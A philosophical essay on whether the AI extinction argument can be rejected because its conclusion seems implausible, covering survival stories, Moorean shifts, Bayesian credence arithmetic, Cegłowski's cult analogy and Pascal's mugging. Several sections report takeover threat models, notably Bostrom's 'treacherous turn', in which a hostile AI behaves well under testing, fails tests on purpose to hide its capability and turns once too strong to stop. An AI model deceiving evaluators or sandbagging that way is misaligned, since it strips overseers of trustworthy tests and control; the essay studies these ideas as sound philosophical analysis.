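# Rejecting the AI extinction argument because its conclusion is implausible

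## The argument and the objection

The AI extinction argument holds that AI will become extremely powerful, that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, and that humanity is therefore at risk. Some prominent researchers take it seriously, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI.

Some critics dispute a particular premise. Many others find the conclusion too implausible to believe and infer that at least one premise must be false, even if they cannot say which. This inference is the implausibility objection. People reason this way every day and are often right to, but whether the inference is justified for AI depends on why they find the conclusion so implausible.

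### Two premises and four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne state the argument in two premises in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, which here means capable of threatening humanity's survival. The second is that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The time frame is a few thousand years, and "destroy" covers some outcomes short of extinction, such as people completely losing control of their own destiny.

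If both premises are true, humanity is destroyed. So in every future where humanity survives AI, at least one premise is false. The three philosophers sort these futures into four "survival stories".

Premise one fails if there is a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds such a system. It also fails if there is a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research and keeps the ban in force. Premise two fails if alignment succeeds, so that extremely powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying anyone. It also fails if oversight succeeds, so that people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

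Cappelen and colleagues think each story is in trouble, and for different reasons. Against a technical plateau they set the recent pace of progress, the money behind it, and the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems. They add that the danger may not require superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might be enough. A ban has to hold everywhere, while every country and company has a reason to defect. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources, as well as the conflict that humanity's own plans to control AI could provoke. Oversight runs through fallible people and fallible switches, and over thousands of years small risks pile up. (A risk of one in a thousand each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years.)

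None of this proves that the stories fail, and critics have challenged particular ones. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that a conflict of goals need not end in destruction, since nation-states have conflicting goals all the time and mostly do not destroy each other. The three philosophers reply that states deter one another because their strength is comparable, and that humanity may have no way to deter something vastly stronger. This is an ordinary philosophical dispute, in which Svarc names a premise and gives a reason to doubt it. Someone who raises the implausibility objection rejects the argument without doing either, and claims that neither is necessary.

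### Turning the argument round

Suppose a household's budget spreadsheet shows £40,000 spent on groceries in March. Each of the hundred entries looks fine at a glance, and the addition is correct. But the bank balance fell by only £600, so the household can infer that an entry is wrong before finding out which.

Philosophers call using the denial of an argument's conclusion as a reason to deny one of its premises a Moorean shift. The name comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* describes a 1939 lecture in which he held up his two hands as proof that an external world exists. Moore answered arguments that nobody really knows such things by saying he was more certain that he knew the object before him was a pencil than he was of any assumption behind those arguments.

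The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005), offers a more generous reading of the shift than plain stubbornness. When a careful reader looks for a flaw in an argument and finds none, either the argument has no flaw or it has one that the reader missed. If the conclusion is absurd enough, the second explanation is better. This reasoning rests on the reader's own fallibility, so if it is dogmatism, it is a modest kind. Kelly, who sympathises with Moore, still admits that it is not easy to see how this position differs from mere dogmatism.

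### The shift in numbers

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1, and a prior is their credence before considering a given piece of evidence. A Moorean shift relies heavily on the constraint that when premises entail a conclusion, a consistent person's credence that all the premises are true cannot exceed their credence in the conclusion. For example, if they give the conclusion one chance in a thousand, they can give the premises, taken together, no more than that.

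Evidence can move these numbers, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

For Kelly's reader, the claim is that the argument is sound, and the evidence is that the reader has searched for a flaw and found none. If a sound argument always survives the search and an unsound one survives it one time in five, the ratio in brackets is 5. After equally careful searches, a reader who began at one in a thousand (odds of 1 to 999) moves to odds of 5 to 999, or about 0.5%, while a reader who began at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) moves to odds of 5 to 9, or about 36%.

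So the prior matters a great deal, and some skeptics are open about relying on it. The online essay *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* sets out a line of reasoning that starts from "a very low prior" and finds the arguments for doom too poor to shift it. That position is coherent, but it is open to revision, because enough evidence can raise any prior above zero. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would take the first reader from one in a thousand to about 11%.

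### What a credence of 1% requires

Proponents sometimes demand that skeptics say which premise is false. The survival stories show why skeptics may be unable to do this and may not need to.

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to a series of up to four tosses of biased coins, one for each story of how humanity survives. If any coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops. Four tails in a row mean destruction. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that each of the other three fails given that those before it have failed. The table gives the result when all four chances are equal. The 68% row is an added calculation, and the other rows are examples from their paper.

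| Chance that each story works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it does not | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | about 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| about 68% | about 32% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% |

A credence of 1% in destruction therefore requires each of the four stories to have about a 32% chance of failing, because 0.32⁴ is roughly 0.01. Someone with this credence thinks each story is about twice as likely to work as to fail. They would be right to refuse to bet everything on a technical plateau, or on alignment, but they can still reject the conclusion with 99% confidence.

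The 32% figure makes the skeptic look a little more modest than they are. When the stories are grouped by premise, the same person gives premise one a 10% chance of being true and premise two a 10% chance given premise one, which are both fairly strong opinions. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point with another calculation. Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80% likely must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of ensuring survival if there is no plateau, to keep the risk of destruction to 5%. Keeping it to 1% would require 95%.

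The probability that each safeguard works also has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, and anyone who assumes they still work will be too optimistic. Grossi (2025) points out in *What are the odds?* that the best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, which help only if they are aligned. Oversight is therefore less likely to work if alignment has failed. Grossi starts from a 50% chance for each story, supposes that half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, and finds that the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. The same adjustment to the 1% skeptic's figures gives about 2%.

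The argument could also err in the other direction. If there are ways to survive that nobody has listed, it overestimates the risk, which helps the skeptic. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), describes a world of many superhuman systems, most of them hostile or indifferent to people, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives without overseeing these systems in any normal sense. Dung concludes that multiplying the probabilities that the known survival stories fail gives only an upper bound on the risk. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and would add Dung's case as a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They argue by analogy that someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party will usually have included the real one.

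That is a reasonable thing to say about parties, which everyone has been to, but it is less reassuring about the next few thousand years of a new technology. Grossi shows that the calculation can settle little here, because nothing in the model fixes how many stories there are. Adding a catch-all story, "something else saves us", at 50% lowers the 6.25% to 3.125%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories at 50% each, the figure drops to 0.39%.

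The implausibility objection amounts to giving a very high probability to a catch-all, since the skeptic is confident that something will go right but cannot say what. Dung's answer to catch-alls applies here too. Nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what they are. A skeptic who cannot describe the scenarios needs some other reason to think that, taken together, they are probable.

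### What skeptics mean, and what they are denying

Some people who call AI extinction absurd mean that it will not happen, some mean that it is very unlikely, and others mean that the idea does not deserve examination. In conversation, people don't separate these claims, but each needs different support.

"It will not happen" is a forecast, but people say it both about things they would give a 1% chance if pressed and about things they would give one in a billion, so it leaves their actual disagreement with proponents unclear. "The probability is very low" is closer to what most careful skeptics believe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told a newspaper in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity is "very unlikely and speculative". Roman Yampolskiy's survey of skeptics,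 *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), describes a camp whose members mostly give superintelligent AI a very small but usually nonzero chance of ever existing.

The claim that the extinction argument deserves no examination is about how to spend attention. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, as Swoboda and colleagues report, has questioned how far worries about extinction merit serious attention. A low probability alone cannot justify ignoring the argument. A householder may think a fire this year very unlikely and still test the smoke alarm, because the test takes little effort and a fire would be terrible. Someone who refuses to examine the argument needs either a reason to think that examining it would take too much attention from other problems (Gebru and Mitchell both say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms) or something close to knowledge that the conclusion is false.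 Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends a kind of dogmatism in the second case, arguing that someone who knows a conclusion is false may stay closed to an argument for it without having found the flaw. This defence does not cover a person whose credence in the conclusion is 1%, because that person does not know it is false.

The objection also depends on which conclusion the skeptic is denying. "Everyone will die" and "there is a 10% chance that everyone will die" are different claims, and people often reject the second because they find the first incredible. A patient told that surgery carries a 10% risk of death can expect to survive without disputing the risk. Taken literally, the two premises imply the stronger claim, that AI will destroy humanity, but Cappelen and colleagues defend a risk estimate of "at least 5%". Surveys also use probabilities. For *Thousands of AI Authors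 on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the analysis singled out those who answered 10% or more.

It is much harder to call a 10% chance of extinction implausible. To say that 10% is far too high, a skeptic has to be well over 90% confident that humanity will survive, which is a substantial claim about the future and needs evidence like any other. The skeptic can fairly object that the surgeon's 10% rests on a record of past operations, while no such record exists for AI. But that is an equally good reason to distrust an estimate of 10% and an estimate of 0.01%.

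### When the shift is sound

A Moorean shift is sound when the grounds for denying the conclusion are independent of the argument and stronger than the combined grounds for its premises. The bank balance meets both conditions. It would not be independent if someone had worked it out from the same faulty spreadsheet. If the household had only a vague memory of spending little that month, that memory might not be stronger than the grounds for the premises.

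The feeling that a conclusion is absurd does not by itself answer the argument for it. Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* asks what "plausible" could mean in the principle behind Moore's reply, which is to keep whichever claim is more plausible. If it means believable at first sight, the principle is false. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, but each whole number can be paired with its double, so there are equally many on the standard definition of size for infinite sets. If "plausible" means believable after careful thought, the verdict depends on the thinker, and a committed believer in doom can use Moore's reply as easily as a skeptic. If it means "more worthy of belief", appealing to the principle only restates the claim that the skeptic is right.

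Moore also had an easier case than the AI skeptic. Seeing a hand in front of one's face is about as good as evidence gets, and nobody has comparable evidence about the year 3000. Philosophers also usually claim only limited protection for common sense. On the view that Kelly explores, purely philosophical argument cannot overturn a Moorean fact, but experience and scientific discovery might. Premise one of the AI extinction argument is largely an empirical claim about what people will manage to build, so even a strict follower of Moore would have to look at the evidence for it.

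Skeptics are more likely to miss the independence condition. For example, the claim that people have always kept control of their machines applies to AI only if AI will resemble earlier machines in the ways that matter, and proponents argue that it will not. The historical pattern may still count as evidence, but unlike the bank balance, it is not independent of the argument, because how far to trust it depends on the point in dispute.

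Skeptics also say that the believers look like a cult, that prophecies of doom have a long record of failure, that nothing like this has ever happened, that killing everyone is too hard, or that someone could always switch the machine off. The last two are objections to premise two and should be judged as such. The first three don't depend on any view about AI, so they are better candidates for a Moorean shift, if they are strong enough.

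## Cegłowski's talk: a persuasive argument from people who look like a cult

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference in Zagreb that people who fear superintelligence look a lot like a cult, and that this is a reason to doubt them even when their arguments seem good. The text of the talk is on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book, also called *Superintelligence*, warns that runaway growth in machine intelligence could end humanity.

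### Six premises and some visitors in robes

Cegłowski first sets out the argument he wants to resist, in six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and some may be far more intelligent than ours.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster.
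5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, so it could redesign itself without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals were, it would want to improve itself.

If all six hold, an AI that reaches human level will soon far surpass it. That is roughly the first premise of the AI extinction argument, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect destruction. For that, Cegłowski adds a claim that is not on his list: an AI's values would not resemble human ones unless somebody carefully designed them to.

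Cegłowski raises plenty of ordinary objections to the argument's premises. He says that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it has a maximum, that a mind may be too interconnected to improve one piece at a time, and that even Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. The rest of the talk is for listeners who still find the argument persuasive after hearing these objections.

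Cegłowski imagines people in robes and beads coming to someone's door to say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. The householder questions them for an hour, finds their case airtight, and ends up more convinced of it than of anything before. On the inside view, the householder should join them. But the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so on the outside view they are obviously a cult. They have a brilliant argument for ignoring that impression, but that argument is also part of the inside view. Cegłowski thinks the householder should trust the outside view.

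Cegłowski sees signs of a cult in the culture around AI risk. He says believers expect a machine with godlike powers, which would offer several routes to immortality. They feel great urgency, they need money, and they justify strange priorities by multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. He also distrusts their method, calling AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about but could not be tested by experiment with the technology of 2016.

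The householder is right to stay unconvinced, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose one in 100,000 robed groups with a prophecy is right, and the groups that are wrong still persuade one listener in ten. Even if a true prophecy persuaded everyone who heard it, being persuaded should raise the householder's odds that the group is right by only a factor of 10, from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000. The result depends equally on how often such groups are right and how often they convince people of false things, though the second gets less attention.

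### Why being convinced may count for little

Cegłowski thinks that number is high for him. When he lived in Vermont, he listened to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to take him. He learned that he is very easy to persuade, and he says AI scenarios give him the same feeling.

Cegłowski found a name for the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who later reposted it on Slate Star Codex. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought he was obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander later read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted him and each other. For example,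 Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these theories had to be false, yet all of them had seemed practically proven, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe instead of weighing such arguments himself.

In terms of Bayes' rule, he is saying that false arguments in this field convince him as often as true ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so being convinced should not change how likely he thinks the conclusion is. Kelly's reader, who searches an argument for a flaw and finds none, was in a better position because the search caught some of the bad arguments.

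This is a good defence of the implausibility objection for some people. It requires them to be honest about their own record, and it explains how someone can reasonably reject an argument they admit they can't answer. Alexander thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, since otherwise any salesman or politician could talk them into anything.

Ignoring all arguments supports Cegłowski's conclusion less than he needs, because a listener who does so keeps whatever credence they started with. Alexander points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, and a person who grew up among believers in AI doom could use the same defence to go on believing. In ancient history, Alexander can defer to a consensus of professors. On AI the experts disagree, and some of the most eminent are worried, so deferring to them does not produce a credence near zero.

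Alexander applies this attitude only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning nearly everywhere else. He admits that although people who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

### Betting against the Wright brothers

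In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response accepts that surface signs of crankishness should count for something, but denies that they can settle the matter. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without looking at the physics and engineering, would have lost.

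Someone betting this way would have lost on the Wright brothers. Had they bet at even odds against two hundred would-be fliers, of whom one succeeded, they would have won 199 times. The example was chosen because we know how it came out, but it does show that this way of betting misses every "first", however good the evidence for it. MIRI makes the point again with the agronomist Norman Borlaug. Had he predicted that his work would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since almost nobody could truthfully have said such a thing. MIRI concedes that missing every first is acceptable when experiments are cheap and people can try again. It is a much worse policy when the first instance may be the last, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether AI is such a case.

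MIRI's other argument is that once a listener has heard somebody's reasons, it hardly matters whether the speaker looks like a crank. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, explains it with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the path slippery only by way of the sprinkler:

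P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky thinks authority works the same way. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments. So a person who has the argument in hand has little left to learn from who believes it:

P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

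He adds the condition that the listener must know enough to follow the argument. Otherwise it is only "impressive noises". A listener who can't follow it observes only their own feeling of conviction, which could come from a good argument or a skilled persuader.

Another example in the same essay shows why this matters. When two dice are rolled, the result of one gives no information about the other. But someone who knows that they add up to 7 can infer from a 6 on the first that the second shows a 1. Similarly, a listener who feels convinced has less reason to think that the argument is good after learning that the speaker could convince people of nearly anything. Cegłowski says that many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart" and can argue people into the ground, which is relevant for a listener who cannot check the steps of their argument.

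Even listeners who can follow every step may not have heard the whole case. Yudkowsky accepts that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the speaker left out. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that speakers rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to judge them, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people err more often by trusting authority too much.

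The history of AI risk has an example of the missing counterargument. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in the early and mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be highly confident that AI would go from modest to overwhelming ability very fast, because proponents had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slower rise. When people later published such arguments, a number of readers moved towards the slower view. A careful listener in 2005 could therefore have followed every step of the case for a fast rise and still been badly placed to judge it.

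Michael Huemer argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) that on controversial questions, it is usually better to trust experts or give up on an answer than to weigh the arguments oneself. Fantl adds that the less expertise people have, the less surprising it is that they can't find the flaw in a misleading argument, so the more easily they can dismiss it and keep what they know. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes dismissal easier. One reason for doubt is that an amateur who is bad at finding flaws in arguments about AI is probably also bad at knowing that AI will not destroy humanity.

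So the outside view still has some force for a listener who can't judge the arguments, but that listener has to look at all the believers. MIRI says that the field looks respectable even from the outside, and lists people such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, who don't look much like members of a cult. Cegłowski can reply that the idea is especially good at taking in smart people, so their support proves nothing. That may be true, but then he can't count the odd behaviour of less distinguished believers as strong evidence against the idea either, unless he thinks that odd people are less likely to gather around a true idea than a false one, and they might be attracted to true ideas about the end of the world as well.

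### How often absurd things come true

People also judge a claim by how it sounds, whoever makes it. Yudkowsky called this the absurdity heuristic in a 2007 essay, which Alexander quotes at length in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky thinks this rule of thumb is often fine, since most things do not fall upwards. But he describes three situations in which it misleads, including when somebody knows the underlying laws and can calculate that a helium balloon will rise. More broadly, people make the same mistake when they ignore any abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, because its result sounds silly.

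His remaining case is the distant future, where surface appearances change too much for the rule to work. In 1913, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for the "absurd" statement that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd would have done better to say "I don't know".

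He gives no count to support this, and people can easily be misled by remembering only the absurd predictions that came true. The logarithmic score, a standard rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, makes the claim more precise. If a skeptic gives 1% to each of a hundred absurd-sounding predictions and someone else gives each one 50%, the skeptic scores worse only if at least 15 come true. But if the skeptic gives each prediction a one-in-a-million chance, six are enough. The rule of thumb is therefore much safer for calling a prediction unlikely than for calling it impossible.

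Alexander believes in AI risk, which many others find absurd, but he doubts that anybody can avoid dismissing some ideas as absurd. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as a skyscraper and as long as Ireland, and a reader complained that he had given no argument. Alexander replied that any argument would eventually have relied on calling something ridiculous without further proof. If he had shown that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he had checked that too, he would have been assuming that they have no secret construction technology.

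Alexander thinks it is fine to call Neom absurd to readers who already agree, but he objects when someone claims to settle a dispute between two sides and then dismisses one side as absurd. He once looked for rebuttals to a book on extrasensory perception, found only people laughing at it, and felt they were getting in the way of the real arguments he needed. By that standard, calling a claim absurd is a poor contribution to the debate about AI, even though everyone in the debate relies on some such judgment.

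Alexander also suggests asking why anyone believes the claim. To dismiss Neom, he had to explain why a government would put $500 billion into something impossible, and he thought the king's megalomania and his subjects' fear of speaking up were enough. Much of Cegłowski's talk offers a similar explanation for belief in AI doom. If intelligent people believe in it because of a disguised religious impulse, their belief is weaker evidence that the danger is real. Alexander is uneasy about this step even when he takes it himself, because it explains away an opponent's view by their motives, a kind of argument he hates and thinks always fails.

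### An AI that passes every test

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, also compares people who worry about AI to religious believers, but he does it to examine one step in their reasoning. He writes with some sympathy for them and says that legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

Skeptical theism is a reply to the problem of evil. Critics of belief in God point to suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They argue that if it seems pointless, it probably is, and a good God would not have allowed it. Skeptical theists answer that humans know too little to conclude that the suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons they can't understand.

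Bostrom rejects a similar inference, that an AI is safe because it seems safe. Critics had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a sealed environment and testing it until it was clearly benevolent. Bostrom replied that an AI with hostile goals would realise that it could get out by behaving well. It would cooperate until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and then make what he calls a "treacherous turn". It might even fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it was.

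Critics of skeptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but a skeptical theist cannot rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thinks Bostrom's reply has a similar problem. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then one of the systems people were using in 2015, such as Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might have been dangerous and waiting to act.

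One response is to call this consequence absurd and conclude that the treacherous turn argument is flawed. People rely on past behaviour whenever they use technology, and refusing to do so resembles David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone sensibly ignores. This is a narrow Moorean shift, since it would defend relying on tests without showing that AI is harmless. The opposite response is to accept the consequence and conclude that people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between the two.

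The choice looks less stark under Bayes' rule. If a dangerous AI would pass a safety test exactly as often as a safe one, a pass is no evidence either way, just as Alexander's being convinced by an argument was no evidence that it was true. But then someone who thought the AI was unlikely to be dangerous before the test should still think so after it passes. Hardly anyone in 2015 had a reason to think that Watson was plotting, and the fact that a plotting Watson would have kept quiet about it was not a reason to think so.

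In practice, the test may catch some dangerous systems. If safe systems always pass and half the dangerous ones fail, someone who initially thinks a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous should lower that to about 5% after it passes. Bostrom is still right that a pass is weaker evidence of safety when an AI is better at deception. The serious problems arise only from the stronger claim that no test result could ever reassure anyone. Danaher gives several reasons for thinking that Bostrom means something close to this, including that Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against one proposed safeguard after another.

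### Naming the faulty step

One of Cegłowski's objections to the argument itself was that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a superintelligence would not devote itself to making paperclips. (A machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips is the standard example of an intelligent system with a disastrous goal.) MIRI answered that a corporation can pursue a simple aim, such as maximising its value, in very complicated ways. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop a related objection much more carefully in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, and they say exactly where they think the argument fails.

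Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They think both are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. An AI would need general intelligence like a person's, but more of it, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

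They argue that the argument fails even if it uses either meaning of "intelligence" consistently. A program with purely instrumental intelligence plays superb chess but knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But an AI that can do that should also be able to ask whether winning is worth killing people for. Human beings reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so it is unclear why a far more intelligent system could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning.

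The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent AI could consider such thoughts but denies that it would accept them. He argues that the AI would judge any other goal by its present one, because it has no other standard. An AI that wants paperclips will ask whether switching to protecting ecosystems would produce more paperclips, and will usually find that it would not. Greater intelligence also makes a mind less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more Go games won", it is false that sparing humanity is better, other things being equal, and the AI is too intelligent to believe it.

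A reader may be convinced by Müller and Cannon and then by Häggström's reply, much as Alexander was convinced by Velikovsky and then by his critics. Müller, Cannon and Häggström all admit that they might be wrong. In this case, though, the reader can see what the disagreement depends on. Häggström concedes that his reply partly assumes what it needs to show, because it takes for granted that an AI can have a fixed final goal of this kind. That assumption could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three hold, the true morality might favour replacing human beings with something that feels more pleasure.

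An objection in this form can change a reader's estimate of the risk by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a reader would otherwise put the risk at 10% and gives each of the three claims a 50% chance of being true. If the reader also treats the claims as independent and assumes that the true morality would protect humanity, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%, and the estimated risk falls to 8.75%. For this objection alone to lower the estimate to 1%, the reader would have to be about 97% sure of each claim.

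## Pascal's mugging: whether AI risk rests on a tiny probability

A reader who has lowered their estimate of the risk to 1% may still hear that they should act on it because the loss would be so enormous. Many skeptics think this is a trick that could persuade people to act against any disaster, however unlikely, if somebody described it as big enough. Philosophers call the trick Pascal's mugging, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of eternal happiness was reason enough to believe in God.

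### Why Pascal hands over his wallet

Yudkowsky introduced the mugging in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

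The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky could not see why that was enough reason to refuse. In one standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. A few extra symbols can describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In Yudkowsky's example, the probability is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, and multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

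Yudkowsky was worried about AI design. A person would laugh at the mugger, but an AI that followed the rule exactly would pay him, and might neglect the whole Earth for the sake of imaginary magicians. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over five dollars.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back 100 the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres instead. Pascal sensibly replies that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any amount of happiness, which would make a large promise no harder to keep than a small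 one.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. According to standard decision theory, as Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a rational person chooses whatever has the highest expected value, measured in units of how good each outcome is for them. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has the powers and will use them as promised. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected gain from paying is:

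10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

One defence of maximising expected value is that it works in the long run, since the average result of many bets is very likely to be close to the expected value of each. Pascal would not live long enough to benefit from this, because even if he accepted such an offer every second for 80 years, he would have about one chance in four million of ever receiving what he was promised. Kosonen points out that in some such cases, refusing is the policy most likely to turn out best.

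Refusing to pay is a good Moorean shift, because nearly everyone is more certain that Pascal should keep his wallet than they are of the rule that would require him to give it up. But this shift only rejects a claim about what Pascal should do. The mugger's honesty was already improbable, and the absurdity of paying him doesn't make it any less probable.

### Large stakes and small probabilities

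In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski says that "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." He calls the multiplication a parlor trick. He quotes Bostrom, who represents the happiness of each future life as a teardrop of joy and says the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski thinks anyone who accepts such numbers will conclude that working on malaria or war is irrational. He compares this to communism, under which people were told that a perfect future excused present shortages.

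The comparison with the mugger works only if an AI catastrophe is extremely improbable, and large stakes do not make it so. Yudkowsky complained about this inference in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). His examples were cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and the possibility that physics allows an infinite future. When he mentioned the large payoff, people called it Pascal's Wager and assumed from then on that the probability was tiny. He describes their reasoning about cryonics in four steps:

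1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore, the argument for it works even if the probability is tiny.
3. Therefore, the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore, there is no point in thinking about it.

The case for reducing AI risk might hold even if the probability of extinction were small, but it is an easy mistake to infer from this that the probability is small. A warning against smoking at a petrol station would likewise be sensible whether the chance of an explosion were small or large. Yudkowsky faults Pascal's wager both for relying on a tiny probability and for ignoring equally tiny chances of the opposite payoff, such as a rival god who punishes Christians. A critic who compares AI risk to the wager has to show that the argument about AI shares at least one of these faults.

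Some skeptics have separate grounds for thinking that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a trillion. They can compare the argument for AI risk to Pascal's mugging without arguing in a circle, but their objection then rests on those grounds, and the comparison adds no further support.

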